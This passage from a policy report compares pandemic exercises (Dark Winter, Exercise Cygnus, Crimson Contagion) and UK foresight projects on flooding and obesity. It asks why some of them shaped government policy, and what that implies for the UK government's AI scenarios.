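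Governments also kept proposing the same policies, often without mentioning that an earlier strategy had contained them. Only one of the 14 strategies built on a formal, independent evaluation of the one before. Ministers therefore had little way of knowing whether a policy had failed because it was a bad idea or because nobody had carried it out.

### Three pandemic exercises

The flood and obesity teams spent years gathering evidence, but pandemic exercises are more like RAND's AI games. Three of these exercises preceded real emergencies, so we can compare the problems players noticed with the ones governments had fixed in time.

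**Dark Winter** was a simulated smallpox attack that Johns Hopkins University's centre for biodefence and three other institutions organised at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, in June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and other former officials played his advisers. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in three states, and the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine. Within two weeks the disease had reached 25 states and the vaccine was running out. The players learned that leaders knew little about biological attacks, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that federal and state governments could easily clash over who was in charge.

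The United States soon bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the much larger order followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn. The Dark Winter exercise may have influenced which threat officials thought of first, since Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly received a briefing on it that September. Critics also argued that the exercise overstated how easily smallpox spreads by assuming that each patient would infect about ten others.

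The American government found it easier to buy vaccine than to use it. From early 2003, it tried to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but only around 40,000 took part. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded in 2005 that officials had never properly explained why the programme was needed. In 2010 a commission set up by Congress gave the country an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. Dark Winter had warned about hospitals and leadership as well as vaccine, and those problems were much harder to solve with a single purchase.

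Public Health England ran **Exercise Cygnus**, a three-day British exercise, for the Department of Health in October 2016. About 950 participants responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that social care could not cope with the number of patients hospitals would need to discharge.

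In response to Cygnus, the government set up a board to act on the findings, and officials drafted emergency legislation that later became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the other work stalled when departments moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The public inquiry into the pandemic heard that by June 2020 the government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 lessons. The public could not press for the rest, because the government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

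The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, concentrating on influenza and on coping with large numbers of sick and dying people instead of stopping the disease from spreading. Cygnus had the same limitation, since it began in the seventh week of an outbreak, when containment had already failed. Even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons from Cygnus, it would have been poorly prepared to contain Covid-19. A smaller coronavirus exercise earlier in 2016 had raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing.

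The US Department of Health and Human Services organised **Crimson Contagion** from January to August 2019 with 12 states and many hospitals, companies and local health departments. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, and the designers assumed that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. A draft report that October described confusion about which federal agency was in charge, too little money for the response, and too little domestic production of protective equipment.

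The first reports of Covid-19 came about two months later. When *The New York Times* published the draft's findings in March 2020, the White House pointed to an executive order on influenza vaccines that President Trump had signed in September 2019. That order could not settle who was in charge or produce more masks. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, added the health department's leadership of public-health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes. One reason was the department's persistent failure to establish clear roles, which players had also encountered in the 2019 exercise.

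All three exercises identified real weaknesses. They are good evidence that experienced players can find gaps, but much weaker evidence that governments will then close them. The British inquiry recommended that the government publish a report within three months of each major exercise and an action plan within six. Under that rule, Cygnus's findings would have been public by January 2017, three years before Covid-19 reached the UK.

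### What might explain the differences

People who study these cases usually mention timing, an official owner, a clear question, money and follow-up. The table compares the flood and obesity projects and the pandemic exercises on all five. The entries are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some.

| Exercise | Timing | Official owner | Clear question | New money | Follow-up |
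|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding | Before a new strategy | Defra | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Tackling Obesities | Before a new strategy | Department of Health | Broad | Yes | Mixed |
| Dark Winter | Before a real attack, by chance | None | Yes | Yes, after the attack | Mostly on vaccine |
| Cygnus | Before a competing emergency | Department of Health | Yes, but only about influenza | Little | Stalled |
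| Crimson Contagion | Months before a pandemic | Health department, with disputed authority | Yes, but only about influenza | Little | Almost no time |

Of the explanations for why some exercises influenced policy, timing has the most support. Future Flooding and Tackling Obesities both appeared shortly before the government was due to publish a strategy, when officials needed material. Dark Winter mattered more because of attacks that its organisers could not have planned for. This fits the view of forecasters at the Metaculus workshop that governments act more readily after a scare. A team can only partly control its timing, but it can find out when a department will next write a strategy or a budget and keep its work ready for the months after an incident.

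An official owner seems to help, but Cygnus had one and still stalled. The owner also needs authority over the whole problem. Experts told Dunleavy and colleagues that the obesity project had described changes across society, but that the government had then left one department to make them. A health department cannot redesign streets or the tax system by itself. Crimson Contagion also showed that its owner lacked clear authority over the other agencies.

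A clear question made the flood project easier to use, and Dunleavy and colleagues found the same across the programme. But a clear question can also be too narrow. Cygnus let its designers measure how the country would cope with influenza at its peak, but ministers learned little from it about how to prevent a coronavirus from reaching that point. A team can reduce this risk by following a precise question with a broader one, such as which conclusions would change if the disease were different.

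Funding is partly a result of a foresight project's influence, so it cannot fully explain that influence. The flood budget, for example, rose after ministers had accepted the case for spending more. Funding for follow-up is different, because a team can set it aside before anyone knows how ministers will respond. The Environment Agency's continued use of the flood project's methods, including in its plan for the Thames, probably did more to sustain the project's influence than any launch event could have.

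Penning-Rowsell and colleagues suggest another explanation, that officials welcome findings that suit them. Future Flooding threatened no powerful group and supported what civil servants already wanted to do. Tackling Obesities implied restrictions on food companies, and the strategy that followed contained few. If this is the main explanation, better timing and clearer questions will do little to help a report whose advice would cost an influential industry money.

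These cases cannot show which explanation matters most. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only five exercises. Several factors also tend to occur together, since a department that wants a project is more likely to own it, fund it and schedule it well. Anyone filling in the table also knows which exercises succeeded, which makes it easy to call their timing good. The explanations are much more useful as a checklist for planning an exercise than for predicting whether it will work.

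### What this implies for the UK's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that its AI scenarios are widely used, but it is so far the only source for this. The claim may well be true, but a similar claim about Intelligent Infrastructure and the Department for Transport also sounded plausible until the department's own account cast doubt on it. The health department's case study is better evidence because it identifies a department and shows that officials used the scenarios in their analysis, though it does not yet show that the department changed a decision.

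The scenarios meet some items on the checklist better than others. The first set was ready for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 2026 set wasn't timed for a particular decision, though departments can use it whenever they next write a strategy. The scenarios also have no owner, whereas Defra owned Future Flooding. The Office publishes them and leaves each department to decide what to do, so nobody could end up responsible for an issue that cuts across departments, such as tax revenue lost to automation.

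The scenarios also don't address a single clear question, because the Office designed them for every department. That is reasonable for a shared resource if each department adds its own question, as the health department did. A consultant told Dunleavy and colleagues that reading other people's scenarios is "notoriously boring", and they suggested involving future users much more closely in building them. So departments that adapt the scenarios will probably get more from them than those that only circulate the document.

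The findings may also be less welcome than those on flooding. Engineers, insurers and researchers could all support more spending on flood defences. But companies that the government hopes will invest in Britain would oppose some responses to the AI scenarios, such as licensing developers or taxing their profits. If the government adopts only the convenient measures, a later evaluator could find that the scenarios were cited in many strategies but changed little.

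The Office could start collecting better evidence now. Before a workshop, each department could write down the decision it expects to make, its budget and its reasons. Afterwards, the department could record what it changed and why, and an outside body could check a year later whether the change had lasted. This would not prove that the scenarios caused every change, since other news would arrive in the meantime. But it would preserve a record of what departments had already intended to do, which evaluators cannot recover by interviewing people seven years later.
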